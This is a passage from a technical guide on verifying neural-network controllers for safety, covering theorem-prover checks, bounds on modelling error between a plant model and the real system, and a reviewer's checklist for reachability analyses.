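Daggitt and colleagues checked the safety proof in four theorem provers. The provers do not recheck the verifier's result about the network, so an error in that result would invalidate the whole proof. The same paper proves that a drug-dosing device with a ReLU controller keeps the drug concentration from exceeding a limit. That proof also covers the times between doses, because the model has a formula for how each dose is absorbed and decays. The disadvantage of this approach is that someone has to find the right condition on the network.

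### From the model to the real system

Tran and colleagues had only a plot as evidence that the braking car's equations match the driving simulator, and small errors can add up. If the error in the model's speed grew by 0.01 m/s at each step, the car's position would be off by 5.4 m after 128 steps unless the controller corrected for it. That is more than the 1.88 m between the stopped car and the obstacle.

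A verdict applies to the real plant only if the model comes with an error bound. Suppose the plant follows

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+e_k$$

and every error $e_k$ lies in a known bounded polyhedron. The analysis can treat $e_k$ as a disturbance, and a "safe" verdict then covers the real plant as well. Bak and Duggirala likewise count modelling error among the bounded inputs, together with sensor noise.

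The engineer can get a first estimate of the bound by computing $x_{k+1}-Ax_k-Bu_k$ for every recorded step. The largest value in the data is only a lower limit on the worst error, since other states may give larger errors. A proof needs a margin with a physical justification, such as a limit on tyre friction or road slope. The bound also has to hold throughout the computed reachable sets. If these extend beyond the region the data cover, the engineer has to collect more data or justify the bound there in another way.

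### A reviewer's checklist

1. Confirm that the analysis used the same weights, input scaling, units and control period as the deployed system.
2. Find out whether the run was exact throughout. If it used boxes or hulls, treat an "unsafe" verdict as provisional.
3. Check which instants the verdict covers, and ask for a bound on the motion between them.
4. For each disturbance, ask what keeps it constant within a step. If nothing does, the model needs an enclosure of faster changes.
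5. Ask how close the reachable sets come to the unsafe set. A margin of $10^{-7}$ is worth little if the solver's tolerance is $10^{-6}$.
6. Ask for certificates in exact arithmetic, or at least for a second run with a different LP solver and tighter tolerances.
7. Ask for a bound on the difference between the deployed controller's commands and the model's.
8. Simulate a few thousand random runs of the model and check that every state lies in the computed set for its step. A single state outside by more than rounding error reveals a mistake.
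9. Enlarge the unsafe set until it overlaps the reachable states, run the analysis again, and replay the counterexample. A tool that still reports "safe" is not working.
10. Compare the horizon with how long the system will operate. If the system runs for longer, ask for an invariant or a containment proof.
11. Ask for the plant model's error bound, the evidence for it, and the region of states where it holds.
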